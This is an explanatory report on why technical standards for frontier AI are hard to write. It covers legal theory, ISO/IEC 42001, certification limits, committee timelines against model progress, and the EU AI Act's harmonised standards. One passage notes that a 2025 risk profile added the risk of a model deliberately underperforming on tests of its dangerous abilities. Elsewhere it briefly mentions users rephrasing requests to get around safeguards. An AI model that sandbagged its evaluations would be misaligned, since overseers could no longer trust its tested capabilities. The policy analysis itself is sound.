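# Technical standards for frontier AI: why they are hard to write for fast-changing models

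## What technical standards are and why frontier AI models are hard to standardise

A technical standard is a document in which a recognised body sets out, usually by consensus, requirements or guidance for repeated use. Standards specify, for example, the shape of a plug and the tests that a child's car seat must pass. The main international standards bodies began joint work on artificial intelligence (AI) in 2017. Much of the argument since then has been about frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time, such as the large language models behind the best-known chatbots. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, and companies can build it into many products.

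Governments, standards bodies and AI developers would all like a written definition of a safe frontier model. To be useful in law, the definition has to be specific enough that developers can tell in advance what counts as compliance, and durable enough that it does not need rewriting for every new model. Meeting both requirements is hard because a definition that names a particular test or safeguard becomes outdated as the technology changes, and making it vague enough to last may leave inspectors with nothing to check.

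### Who writes standards, and how they come to bind

A standard is usually defined as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. This definition comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), and *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), adopts it. It covers documents with very different levels of detail. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* (2023) describes the US standard for child car seats, which runs to more than 18,000 words and specifies the temperature at which testers must wash the dummy's clothes (71 to 82 °C). A ​document this detailed, which sets out exactly what to build,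 test or measure, is a technical specification. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is far less detailed, listing the characteristics of trustworthy AI without prescribing a particular evaluation for any of them.

Most standards bodies are private non-profits, and most of the people who draft their standards work in the industry concerned. ISO and IEC operate worldwide, and CEN and CENELEC are their European counterparts. Government involvement varies. In the United States, federal officials are one group of participants among many, while the EU and China rely less on the private sector to decide technical content. In an essay on safety standards for advanced AI, O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung give the usual case for this system, which is that it collects the views of technical experts and can revise a text faster than a legislature can. They also list drawbacks, including the risk that industry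 captures the process, weak democratic accountability, and the fact that a single standard often costs hundreds of dollars to read.

The industry-led model works best where the question is technical and people broadly agree on the goal, as they do with car seats. People drafting AI standards soon face questions that are not purely technical. For example, the EU has asked its standards bodies to address how "representative" a dataset is, and the Ada Lovelace Institute asks whether that is a mathematical, legal or moral question.

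A standard has no legal force on its own. A legislature or regulator can give it force most directly by writing it into law, as happened with the US car-seat standard. A law can also refer to a private body's document, which US lawyers call incorporation by reference. In the EU, the European Commission requests "harmonised standards" to support a particular law. If a company follows one, the authorities presume that its product meets the requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity"). Following the standard remains optional, but the European Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that such standards form part of EU law.

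Other routes need no legislation. A government department can refuse to buy from suppliers that do not comply with the standard. Private certifiers and auditors can check companies against it. In a lawsuit, a court deciding whether a company behaved reasonably may look to the standard, although compliance does not always protect the company from liability. The exact wording of a voluntary standard can therefore matter a good deal to a firm that never agreed to it.

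### Precise rules and open-ended norms

Lawyers use "standard" to mean nearly the opposite. In legal theory, a standard is a requirement such as "take reasonable care", and a court decides what it requires only when applying it. A requirement whose content the lawmaker settles beforehand is called a "rule". The car-seat standard is a rule in this sense, because it specifies even washing temperatures in advance. "Open-ended norm" is a less ambiguous name for what lawyers call a standard.

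Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, illustrates the choice between precise and open-ended rules with water pollution. A lawmaker can list the hazardous substances that nobody may release into the water supply, or forbid the release of "hazardous substances" and let the courts decide after a release which ones count. Kaplow (1992) argues in *Rules Versus Standards* that the list costs more to write, because someone has to study the substances first, but the open-ended version costs more to use, because every firm has to guess what a court would hold and every court has to work out the answer. The precise rule is therefore worth its cost when cases are frequent and alike. It also tends to steer behaviour better, since firms can find out more cheaply what it requires before they act.

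The argument fits in one line of arithmetic. Let F be the extra cost of writing the precise rule, s the saving each time someone applies it, n the number of similar cases a year, and T the number of years before the rule needs rewriting. The precise rule pays if

n × s × T > F.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the rule costs $2 million more to write and saves $20,000 a case. It pays for itself after 100 cases, which takes two years at 50 cases a year. If the technology makes the rule obsolete after one year, the savings have recovered only half of the extra cost, and the drafters have to start again.

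Rapid change shortens T and also makes this year's cases unlike last year's, which lowers n, already small because only a handful of companies build frontier models. On these terms, precise rules for frontier AI do not look worth writing. However, an open-ended norm gets its content only after the harm has happened, and if the harm is a catastrophe, a well-reasoned judgment afterwards is of little use. The value of clear guidance in advance, s, could therefore be very large for a few decisions.

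Kaplow also distinguishes how detailed a law is from when its content is settled, which people tend to confuse. The tax code is both detailed and settled in advance, whereas a jury asked to name a fair tax payment would produce something much cruder. An open-ended norm can work almost like a rule if everyone knows what courts will consult. For example, if judges are known to rely on a certain government study of hazardous substances, firms can read it. A published technical standard can similarly indicate what counts as "reasonable care" in AI, and a standards body can replace it without anyone amending the statute. That probably explains a good part of the appeal of standards to lawmakers facing a fast-moving technology.

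### Requirements on design, performance and management

A technical standard can set design, performance or management requirements. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, distinguish three stages at which a regulator can intervene: when a firm plans, when it acts, and when the results appear. A design requirement, which they call technology-based, prescribes equipment or steps. A performance requirement sets a result and lets the firm choose the means. The Mercatus Center, a US research centre, credits the Federal Aviation Administration's performance-based approach with letting the means of compliance adapt as technology changes. A management requirement obliges the firm to study its own risks, write its own procedures and keep records, and a management standard is made up of such requirements.

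Food safety shows how a management requirement works. US meat inspectors used to examine carcasses by sight and smell, a method known as "poke and sniff", which is poor at detecting microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began requiring each plant to map its production process, find the points where it could control a hazard, set its own limit for each point and monitor those points. Inspectors review the plan and the records, and they can still take samples of the meat.

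Coglianese and Lazer argue that performance requirements suit industries whose results the government can measure cheaply, while design requirements suit industries with similar firms and stable technology. They see the strongest case for management requirements where neither condition holds, provided the regulator can tell a good plan from a bad one. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) place AI in this last group. They cite studies that found less toxic air pollution and fewer foodborne illnesses after management rules took effect. They still leave room for narrow prescriptions where a risk is well specified. For example, a regulation could require a chatbot to answer a request for self-harm instructions with details of a crisis line.

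Experience with food and pollution rules applies only partly to frontier AI. Regulators could use illness figures to tell whether the meat rules worked. A rule meant to prevent a rare disaster produces no such figures, so a bad management system may look the same as a good one for years.

Incentives differ too. In Coglianese and Lazer's model, a firm will plan voluntarily if the payoff it expects from carrying out the plan, E(M), exceeds the cost of planning, C, and it will carry out the plan if the actual payoff, M, is positive. A Massachusetts law requires firms to plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals but doesn't require them to follow the plans, so it relies on M being positive often enough. In one survey, about 80% of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects. When M is negative, the regulator has to enforce the execution as well as the planning. M is plausibly negative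 for costly safeguards against catastrophic misuse, since the developer pays for them and nearly all of the benefit goes to other people.

### One aim written three ways

One example of an open-ended norm is that a model must not give serious help in making a biological weapon. "Serious" has no agreed measure, so an inspector would have little basis for deciding whether a model complies.

A drafter who wanted a design requirement might write: *the developer shall remove documents on a listed set of dangerous laboratory methods from the training data, and shall run a filter that blocks questions about them.* An inspector would search a sample of the training data for the listed material and confirm that the filter is switched on. These checks are simple, and the developer knows what it has to do. But the developer would still be in full compliance if the model were connected to a search engine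 and looked up the removed material while answering, or if a more capable model worked out a missing step from ordinary biology.

The same aim, written as a performance requirement, could read: *people without training in biology who use the model shall score no more than five percentage points higher on a fixed set of planning tasks than similar people who have only web search.* The inspector runs the trial, or checks someone else's, and compares the scores. The developer chooses how to meet the limit. However, the tasks only approximate the real activity, and somebody has to justify the figure of five. A new tool or prompting method can also raise the model's ability after the trial, so that the passing score no longer describes the product in use. Once ordinary web search includes AI-written answers, the comparison group is using a model too, and the gap between the groups no longer shows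 the difference between having a model and having none.

As a management requirement it becomes: *before each release the developer shall assess whether the model could give serious help, set a limit in writing, choose safeguards that keep the model within it, and keep records for outside review.* The inspector reads the assessment, checks that it predates the release and looks for signs that the developer followed its own plan. New tools and training methods hardly affect this wording, because the developer has to consider whatever is current. A change in how models are released would make it unworkable. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) point out in the white paper *Frontier AI Regulation* that developers often use a model internally and try it out on a small scale before they deploy it widely. A model that kept learning from new data would have no clear release date.

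The drawback of this durability is that a company could set its limit far too high and an inspector could still find every document in order. A meat inspector in that position can test the meat, but an AI inspector would have to use a performance trial, which has all the problems just described.

### What makes frontier models a hard case

Many of these problems arise because one model has many uses. A brake that relies on AI can reasonably be tested like any other brake because, as Coglianese and Crum note, it is still a brake. A language model has no such single function. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) argues that the only features common to all of a model's uses tend to be technical ones, such as its size, which don't correspond to any particular harm. It concludes that rules aimed at the model are broad in scope but shallow in substance, and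 recommends regulating applications instead.

Anderljung and colleagues had already given the main reason to doubt that sector rules are enough. Rules for hospitals or banks do not cover a criminal who uses the same model for something else, and the developer may be the last party a regulator can find. The case for sector rules and this objection both seem right, but for different harms. The law already covers an employer who uses a biased hiring tool. Help with a biological weapon has no comparable sector, so standards for that sort of risk keep returning to the model itself.

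The model also changes after release. Customers can fine-tune it (train it further on their own data), and developers and users can connect it to calculators, search engines and other software. Anderljung and colleagues compare it to a carpenter, whose abilities depend partly on the tools available. A certificate for a model therefore covers only one component of a system that other people keep modifying, whereas a certified car seat stays much the same for years.

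Some of a model's abilities are discovered only after deployment, even if the model has not changed, because it can attempt more tasks than any developer can test. Users found, for example, that asking a model to reason step by step improved its answers. Failures can also go unnoticed for years. Long after OpenAI released GPT-3, one user discovered that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction. Researchers dispute whether abilities appear suddenly as models grow, but standards face this problem either way, because a test written in advance covers only what its authors thought to look for.

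Performance requirements also depend on the science of testing, which is immature. In its 2024 plan, NIST judged that several methods needed more work before they could be standardised, including red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and ways of measuring whether safeguards work. Dunietz, Latonero and Roberts (2025) reissued the plan the following April with only minor editorial updates. Of the 28 AI projects that the joint ISO and IEC committee had published by June 2024, three were mainly about measurement.

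NIST warns that a standard written before the science is ready may be ill-founded or even counterproductive, while one that arrives after the technology has moved on is no use. Its plan suggests guidelines and technical reports as a partial solution because standards bodies can produce them faster, though they prescribe less and reflect less consensus. The plan also says that process-oriented frameworks are especially important while good metrics are lacking. Management requirements are therefore partly a stopgap, and the case for them should weaken as testing improves.

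### The 2023 proposal for standard-setting

Anderljung and colleagues did much to shape the policy debate on standards for frontier models. The 24 contributors came from universities, research institutes and companies that the standards would bind (OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft). They proposed that governments create processes for setting safety standards, registration and reporting duties that let regulators see what developers are doing, and ways to secure compliance, which could range from voluntary certification to requiring a licence to deploy or even develop a model.

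Standards would develop in stages. Developers, working with academics and civil society, would pilot safety practices. Those that worked would become accepted best practice, then national and international standards, and eventually perhaps legal requirements. The process would include at least AI ethics and safety experts, AI researchers, academics and consumer representatives, and revisions would continue as models changed.

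The white paper proposed an initial set of standards. Developers should assess each model for dangerous capabilities and for how well they can control it, have outside experts examine it, follow a set protocol that ties how the model is deployed to its assessed risk, and reassess it when new information appears after release. The protocol could lead to unrestricted release, release with safeguards, or no release. Nearly all of these standards are management requirements. They oblige a developer to assess dangerous capabilities without specifying the test or the pass mark because, as the white paper acknowledged, a robust and comprehensive set of evaluation methods did not yet exist.

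They thought self-regulation would probably not be enough, but worried that early government action could cause "ossification", fixing immature practices in law. They proposed putting money and talent into evaluation methods immediately and updating the requirements regularly. This leaves open who would do the updating, and how fast. O'Keefe and colleagues, a group that included three of the contributors, had addressed that question in their earlier essay. They doubted that existing standards bodies were suited to the work and sketched a new one that could start or revise a standard very quickly and would publish its standards free of charge. It would also bar developers from concluding that a system was safe merely because they had completed a checklist.

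## ISO/IEC 42001: an international standard for managing AI

Despite O'Keefe and colleagues' doubts, the existing standards bodies did write standards for AI. The best known is ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO and IEC published on 18 December 2023 (ISO, 2023). It is a management standard for any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI, from a shop with a chatbot on its website to a frontier model developer.

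### How ISO and IEC make a standard

SC 42, a joint committee that ISO and IEC set up in 2017, writes their AI standards. ISO lists the American National Standards Institute as SC 42's secretariat. The committee's members are national standards bodies, and *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (Roberts and Ziosi, 2025) gives the membership as 45 participating countries and 25 observers.

Under ISO's procedure, a proposal first goes to the participating members for a three-month vote. It needs a simple majority and at least five members willing to nominate experts. The experts draft the text in a working group, where they act as individuals, not national delegates. The committee then comments on successive drafts until it reaches consensus, which in ISO's usage means that no important group keeps up its opposition. All of ISO's national members can vote on the draft. It passes if two-thirds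 of the participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative, so if all 45 participating members took part, 30 would have to vote yes. A final two-month vote applies the same test. ISO held this vote for ISO/IEC 42001 from 6 October to 1 December 2023 (ISO, 2023).

Some decisions go ahead despite objections. In October 2024, the committee ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) called a vote on a template for documenting the ethical implications of an AI application, although Germany and the United Kingdom objected.

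Under ISO's planning chart, committees can choose a schedule of 18, 24 or 36 months, counted from the approval of the proposal. On the two longer schedules, roughly the last year is spent on translation, voting, dealing with comments and publication, so a committee that chooses 24 months instead of 36 mostly gives up drafting time.

Some routes are quicker. The shortest takes nine months, according to Standards Norway's training course *Opplæringstrinn II*, and sends a proposal straight to a vote of all members. An outside organisation can also write a "publicly available specification" and submit it to ISO and IEC for approval.

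Even definitions can be slow to update. ISO/IEC 42001 borrows many of its terms from ISO/IEC 22989, a 2022 vocabulary standard that SC 42 has been amending to cover advanced AI. In April 2024, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) put the amendment on the longest development track, 36 months, with publication due in October 2026.

### What the standard requires

India adopted ISO/IEC 42001 word for word as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001 : 2023* (2024). The text has the same outline as ISO's standards for quality and information security, so a company that already follows those can extend its existing system to AI. Top management must adopt an AI policy and assign responsibility for it. The organisation must set criteria for acceptable risk, assess its AI systems against them and choose measures to treat the risks it finds. It must also consider how a system's intended use and foreseeable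 misuse could affect individuals and society. It must audit itself at planned intervals and correct any problems.

An annex lists 38 measures, called controls, for areas such as data quality, event logs and suppliers. An organisation may leave some of them out or design its own. It records its choices and the reasons for them in a "statement of applicability".

ISO/IEC 42001 is an almost pure example of management regulation. It sets no pass mark and prescribes no particular test. Each organisation must distinguish acceptable from unacceptable risks, but it decides where to draw the line. The organisation's objectives for AI have to be measurable only "if practicable".

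The general clauses have aged well because little in them depends on the kind of AI. CEN approved the text of ISO (2023) as a European standard in March 2026 without modification, although European drafters have been writing a separate quality management standard for the EU's AI Act. The detailed guidance is more dated and does not fit a model that writes essays and software very well. Its examples of tasks for which an organisation might set performance criteria are classification, regression, ranking, clustering and dimensionality reduction, all of which involve sorting, estimating or simplifying data. Its sample metric is the F1 score, which combines a classifier's false alarms and misses into one number.

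### One control, from the text to the evidence

Control A.6.2.4 requires an organisation to "define and document" how it will verify and validate its AI system, and to specify the criteria for using those measures. Verification checks that a system meets its specification, and validation checks that it does what people need it to do. The guidance suggests what to document, including the test methods, how well the test data represent the intended use, acceptable error rates and the criteria for release.

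Suppose a developer applies this control to the risk that its chatbot will help someone make a biological weapon. The figures are invented. The developer names the risk in its risk assessment and lists A.6.2.4 in its statement of applicability as part of its response. It writes a test plan with 400 dangerous requests and decides to release the model only if it refuses at least 95% of them. The model refuses 388, or 97%, and a manager signs the release.

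An auditor would expect to see the plan, the criterion, the results and the signature, with dates in the right order. The auditor could also ask who picked the 400 requests and whether the company's internal auditors had looked at the test. If the developer had released the model before writing the plan, the auditor should be able to tell from the dates.

Suppose the model refuses only 364 requests, or 91%. According to the guidance, the developer should reconsider or manage the deficiencies in the intended use or in the performance requirements. It could retrain the model or restrict who may use it. It could also lower the criterion to 90%, record a reason and have the designated manager accept the remaining risk. An auditor might object that lowering the criterion contradicts the company's own policy, but the dispute would still be about that policy, because the standard sets no minimum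 refusal rate.

The 400 requests may also be so crude that almost any model would refuse them, in which case a score of 97% is weak evidence of how the model would respond to a determined user who rephrases the question. The guidance says that test data should represent the intended use. To test for misuse, the developer needs data that represent an attacker's requests, and judging whether it has such data takes knowledge of biology and of how people get around a model's safeguards.

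### What a certificate shows about a model

Anthropic (2025), the developer of the Claude models, announced in January 2025 that the certification firm Schellman had certified its AI management system under the standard. The company described this as independent validation that it had a comprehensive framework to identify, assess and mitigate risks. That description seems fair as long as it is read as a claim about the framework. An outside firm reviewed Anthropic's policies, responsibilities and records and found that they met the requirements, which is stronger evidence than the company's own word.

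The certificate covers Anthropic's management system and is not a finding about any Claude model. ISO/IEC 42006, the rules for certifiers that ISO (2025) published six months after Anthropic's announcement, requires every certificate to state that it does not authorise the labelling of products. A-LIGN's *Certificate of Registration* (2025) for Automation Anywhere, a software company, lists the products and departments that the management system covers, runs for three years, and states that it in no way implies that the company's products are certified. A frontier developer will probably replace its best model several times in three years. The certifier keeps monitoring the company, but a new model does not by itself require a new certificate.

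ISO/IEC 42006 also gives some idea of how deep an audit goes. Each auditor needs at least four years of work in information technology or data protection, at least one year of work related to AI, and 24 hours of training in auditing. The team as a whole must understand the technology it audits. A client can declare before the audit that its source code or raw data are too sensitive to show, and the certifier then decides whether it can do the audit without them. If it cannot, the audit does not go ahead. Certifiers may not advise their clients on AI management or carry out their internal audits, which protects independence to some extent, though the client still chooses and pays the certifier. A team like this should be able to tell whether a company follows its own procedures, but it is much less clear whether it could tell a good test for biological misuse from a poor one.

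### Why some standards spread without help

No law required Anthropic to get the certificate. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees regarded such voluntary adoption as the exception among international AI standards, and the purpose of a standard partly explains why. Some standards let products connect, which gives companies their own reasons to conform. A railway company, for example, loses traffic if its track gauge differs from its neighbour's.

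A recent example in AI is the Model Context Protocol, a common format through which AI agents (models that carry out tasks by operating software) connect to files, databases and other tools. Anthropic released it in November 2024, and two of its main competitors announced their support the next year, OpenAI in March and Google DeepMind in April. They adopted it without needing a law, a certificate or an ISO vote.

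The arithmetic helps explain the speed. If developers connect each of *a* applications to each of *t* tools separately, they need *a* × *t* connectors. With a shared format, each application and each tool needs only one, for a total of *a* + *t*. For 10 applications and 100 tools, that is 110 connectors instead of 1,000. Each firm that joins saves work for itself and makes the format more useful to everyone else.

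Safety standards mostly lack this property. Most of their benefit goes to other people, and a developer that delays a release for testing loses time to its rivals, so these standards usually need outside pressure from a law or from buyers. Large retailers, for example, have required their suppliers to hold certificates. Roberts and Ziosi doubt that pressure from buyers will work as well for AI, because the customers for a general-purpose model are spread over many industries and few have that much leverage. Buyers also have more reason to ask about the security of their own data than about harm to strangers.

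### What fifty experts thought of formal AI standards

Information about who drafts AI standards is sparse, and there are no public datasets on who follows them. Roberts and Ziosi therefore interviewed 50 people with experience of the standards system. Because people who write standards have an interest in seeing more of them, the two researchers used maximum variation sampling, which selects for variety. They included people who write standards in the traditional bodies, people in competing organisations, and people in government and companies who use the standards. The interviews centred on one case, harmful bias in large language models.

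The interviewees said companies do not know which guidance to adopt because there is too much of it. Industry groups and government AI safety institutes publish documents that overlap with formal standards, often sooner and in closer contact with the developers. Certification might help, but a certificate for a language model could soon lose its value because the model keeps changing. Some of the experts thought it made more sense to certify the organisation, as ISO/IEC 42001 does.

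Many of them also doubted that technical committees could settle questions of value. Under the "four-fifths rule" in US employment practice, a group's selection rate may indicate discrimination if it is below 80% of the most favoured group's rate. If an employer hires 50% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, the ratio is 70%, which raises a concern. One interviewee said that deploying a system built to this rule would be illegal in the United Kingdom. The rule also works only for decisions that can be counted. The harm from a language model may lie in how its text describes a group of people, which can't be measured as a selection rate.

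Participation was uneven. One expert estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Another said that large technology companies pay people to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five. Each country has one vote, but a multinational can place its staff on several national committees. Some frontier developers, including OpenAI, were largely absent. The process therefore leaves out both the people most exposed to the harms and some of those who know the newest models best.

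Fourth, interviewees thought that even the special procedures were slow compared with AI development. Some added that wider participation had slowed the work further, because new members joined late and reopened points on which the committee had nearly agreed. Reforms that widen participation may therefore cause more delay.

These findings are useful, but the evidence behind them is narrow. Roberts and Ziosi report what "many" or "some" people thought, without counts, and their sample was chosen for variety, so it could not support percentages anyway. They do not present the case as representative. Bias is unusually contested, and there is far more agreement that a model should not help to build a biological weapon, so the finding about values probably applies less well to catastrophic risks than the one about speed. ISO also funded the research, although the results are unflattering to it.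 *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, repeats several of the same points but cites Roberts and Ziosi for them, so it is not independent evidence.

### How far models advance while a committee works

The complaint about speed can be put into numbers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. Length here means the time a skilled person would need, and a model counts as able to do tasks of a given length if it succeeds about half of the time. In March 2025 METR estimated that this length had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and it noted that growth might have sped up in 2024. If the length doubles every d months, it grows over m months by a factor of

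2^(m/d).

The table applies this to ISO's tracks and to the nine-month path. It includes a four-month doubling time to show how much the result depends on that figure.

| Time to publication | Growth if length doubles every 7 months | Growth if length doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 2.4 times | 4.8 times |
| 18 months | 6 times | 23 times |
| 24 months | 11 times | 64 times |
| 36 months | 35 times | 512 times |

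Suppose the best models can do one-hour tasks when the committee approves a project. If task length doubles every seven months, they can do six-hour tasks by the end of an 18-month track and 35-hour tasks, most of a working week, by the end of a 36-month track. Both tracks start only after the three-month vote on the proposal. Including those months raises the growth over the 36-month track from a factor of 35 to about 48.

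The calculation implies that a test the drafters built around an hour's work would be badly out of date on publication. The requirement in ISO/IEC 42001 to "define and document" tests would be unaffected. METR's tasks mostly involve software, and the calculation does not imply that a model becomes 35 times as dangerous.

### Whether formal bodies should leave new issues to others

Roberts and Ziosi conclude that formal standards bodies should write process and management standards for well-established ("trailing-edge") problems and leave new ("leading-edge") technical questions to faster partners, such as safety institutes and industry consortia, whose specifications would supply the detail. MLCommons, an engineering consortium that writes AI benchmarks, already has a formal liaison with ISO and IEC's AI committees, but the safety institutes' links to the formal bodies appeared weak.

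They considered replacing the formal bodies altogether, as happened when ISO's internet standards lost out to those of the newer Internet Engineering Task Force. They rejected this because companies wanted internet standards, which let products work together. For safety standards, the formal bodies' standing with governments and their certification systems are among the few available ways to press companies to adopt them.

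*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), from the University of California, Berkeley, gives an idea of what a faster, more detailed layer looks like. It adapts general guidance from NIST and from an ISO/IEC standard on risk management for developers of large models. Developers who follow it set limits on unacceptable risk, have people attack the model to find dangerous abilities, track risks that nobody can yet measure, and repeat these steps before each major decision to develop or deploy. The first version came out in 2023. The January 2025 revision added, among other things, the risk that a model deliberately underperforms in a test of its dangerous abilities, and incorporated guidance that NIST had released only six months earlier.

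The profile is more specific than ISO/IEC 42001 about what to look for, but it still leaves the developer to set its own risk limits. It is also voluntary guidance, not backed by national votes. This is a weakness in the proposed division of labour, because whichever partner writes the detail would have to decide how much dangerous help is too much, a question that is both new and political. If that partner is a consortium of developers, the companies would be setting their own limits. The same objection applies equally to the standards body the industry now plans for itself. Roberts and Ziosi warn that ISO's accelerated procedures risk corporate capture because they involve less scrutiny, and a consortium with no outside vote would seem to carry a greater risk.

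The division also assumes that issues eventually settle. If a test method stays useful for one year and a formal standard takes two years to produce, the method never becomes settled enough for the formal body. The partner's document then becomes the standard in practice, although nobody decided that it should.

Both points favour speeding up the formal procedures for at least some documents. With a doubling time of seven months, growth would be 2.4 times during a nine-month procedure, and a careful test might still be useful at the end of it. Over a three-year procedure, growth would be 35 times. Roberts and Ziosi reply that haste would weaken the consensus that gives the formal bodies their authority, and that these bodies would still be slower than a consortium. Their reply is strong for benchmarks, which need frequent replacement and which few national delegates could usefully debate.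 It is weaker for limits on risk, because the vote is much of the reason for using a formal procedure to set them.

The two approaches can also be combined. A safety institute could write a test method, submit it as a publicly available specification and replace it a year later, while the management standard above it stayed the same. National members would get a say on the text without drafting it. But they would have less time to examine it, which would probably be hardest for the groups that Roberts and Ziosi found were already short of time.

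## The EU's harmonised standards for high-risk AI

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, leaves much of its technical detail to standards written by two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC. A company that follows these standards gains a legal advantage that no ISO certificate provides, including one for ISO/IEC 42001. For this to work, the standards must be detailed enough to guide companies and inspectors, and they must exist when the law starts to apply. By early December 2026, one of them, a management standard, had legal effect.

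### How a standard gains legal effect

Since 1985, EU legislators have generally written product law as "essential requirements", which set the results a product must achieve, and left the technical means to standards. In the AI Act, these requirements apply to high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring, law enforcement or critical infrastructure. The provider, meaning the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, must manage risks, govern its data, keep technical documentation and logs, inform the system's users and make human oversight possible. The system must also reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, a requirement that remains open-ended until someone specifies what level is appropriate.

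The European Commission sends the standards bodies a formal request for standards. Its *General FAQ* lists ten areas in which the Commission asked for AI standards, from risk management to conformity assessment (the procedure for checking that a system meets the requirements). Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, drafts the standards. Experts join it through their national standards bodies, and Commission officials attend as observers without a vote. A finished draft goes to a public enquiry, where national bodies vote on it and outsiders can comment, and then normally to a second, formal vote.

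The European Commission next decides whether the standard is good enough, using a checklist it described in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman. A standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible, and it should avoid interpreting the law. If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

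That citation creates the presumption of conformity. An authority that doubts a provider's compliance then has to disprove it, as far as the standard covers the requirement. A provider that complies in some other way has to prove its compliance itself. The European Parliament or a member state can object to a cited standard, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the citation. The Commission can also write its own "common specifications" if the standards are inadequate. In February 2026 it had no plans to do so, though it was considering guidance to fill the gaps.

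### Where frontier models come in

None of the ten areas specifically concerns frontier models. Under the Act, whether a language model is a high-risk system depends on how it is used, not on how capable it is. General-purpose models have separate rules and a code of practice, but following the code does not confer a presumption of conformity.

A frontier model can still end up inside a high-risk product. For example, a software company might sell a tool that ranks job applicants using another firm's language model. The software company is the provider of the high-risk system and is responsible for all of it, including a model whose training it never saw. The draft quality management standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), treats such a model as an external component. The provider has to set criteria for choosing the supplier, monitor the supplier's performance and verify that the component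 meets its requirements. It should also be able to link each version of its product to the version of the model inside. A small company may struggle to get enough evidence from a frontier developer, since few such customers have much leverage.

### From the 2023 request to the first citation

The Commission first requested the standards in May 2023, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI standards process faces probe* (2025). The EU did not adopt the Act until about a year later, so the drafters started work from a proposal. The standards were due in 2025. That February, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of technical detail, structure and scope, and with how they fitted together. The Commission replaced its request in June 2025 to match the final law, but no standard was finished by the end of the year.

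In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work, and at the end of the month they put the draft quality management standard out for public enquiry. The tracking service Digital Policy Alert dates the adoption of the final version, EN 18286:2026, to 12 July 2026. Its citation in the Official Journal took effect on 14 October. The process took 41 months from the first request to the citation, slightly longer than ISO's slowest track, including the initial vote.

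Meanwhile, the EU had postponed most of the Act's high-risk rules, which were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved them to December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as toys. The European Parliament and Council (2026) cited the delayed preparation of standards as a reason in the regulation's recitals. The amendment entered into force on 27 July (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), six days before the original date.

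The law could legally have applied before the standards were ready. Legislators write essential requirements so that authorities can assess a product even where no harmonised standard exists, as the draft of EN 18286 points out. But hardly anyone seems to have wanted to apply a requirement for "appropriate" accuracy to thousands of companies without further guidance, so the delay in the standards also delayed the law.

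EN 18286 appears to be the only one of the requested standards cited so far. *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Arthur Cox, still reported it as the first to be cited on 2 December 2026. The table gives the latest recorded stage of the main standards. The prefix "pr" marks a draft.

| Standard | Subject | Article of the AI Act | Latest recorded stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | 17 | Publication in July 2026, citation in October 2026 |
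| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | Under development, June 2026 |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | 10 | In preparation, October 2025 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | 12 | Draft, July 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | 15 | In preparation, October 2025 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 | Draft, July 2026 |

Even the way the standards divide up the subject has changed. In October 2025, the first part of prEN 18229 was to cover logging, transparency and human oversight. The title of the July 2026 draft, as listed in iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *prEN 18229-1* (2026), mentions only logging. JTC 21 is also preparing supporting standards on bias and on how to evaluate language and image systems.

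### What EN 18286 requires

Article 17 of the AI Act requires every provider of a high-risk system to run a quality management system. The October 2025 draft details what this involves, although the final wording may differ in places. The draft uses "quality" to mean compliance with the Act, whereas in ISO 9001, ISO's general quality standard, the term includes what customers expect.

The provider must write a strategy for complying with the law and make named roles responsible for carrying it out. It needs procedures for design, testing, data and suppliers. It must also monitor each system throughout its use and act on new risks. An annex matches these clauses to the paragraphs of Article 17, and the presumption of conformity covers only what that annex lists.

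A few of the requirements are precise enough to check easily, such as the deadlines for reporting serious incidents. The provider must report an incident within two days if it involves critical infrastructure, within ten days if somebody has died, and within 15 days in other cases. The Act already contains these deadlines, so the standard adds little here beyond the procedures for meeting them.

The draft gives the provider much more freedom on testing, because it prescribes no test and sets no limits of its own for acceptable results. The provider must still write test plans with "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting the results, so it cannot just declare afterwards that they were fine. The tests must also be reproducible and in line with best practice.

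The provider can also choose whether to meet the essential requirements through harmonised standards cited in the Official Journal, common specifications, other standards or its own technical solution. The draft gives the example of an AI fall detector company that relies on a method it developed internally. A provider that takes this route must document which requirements the harmonised standards do not cover for its product and give objective evidence that it meets each of them.

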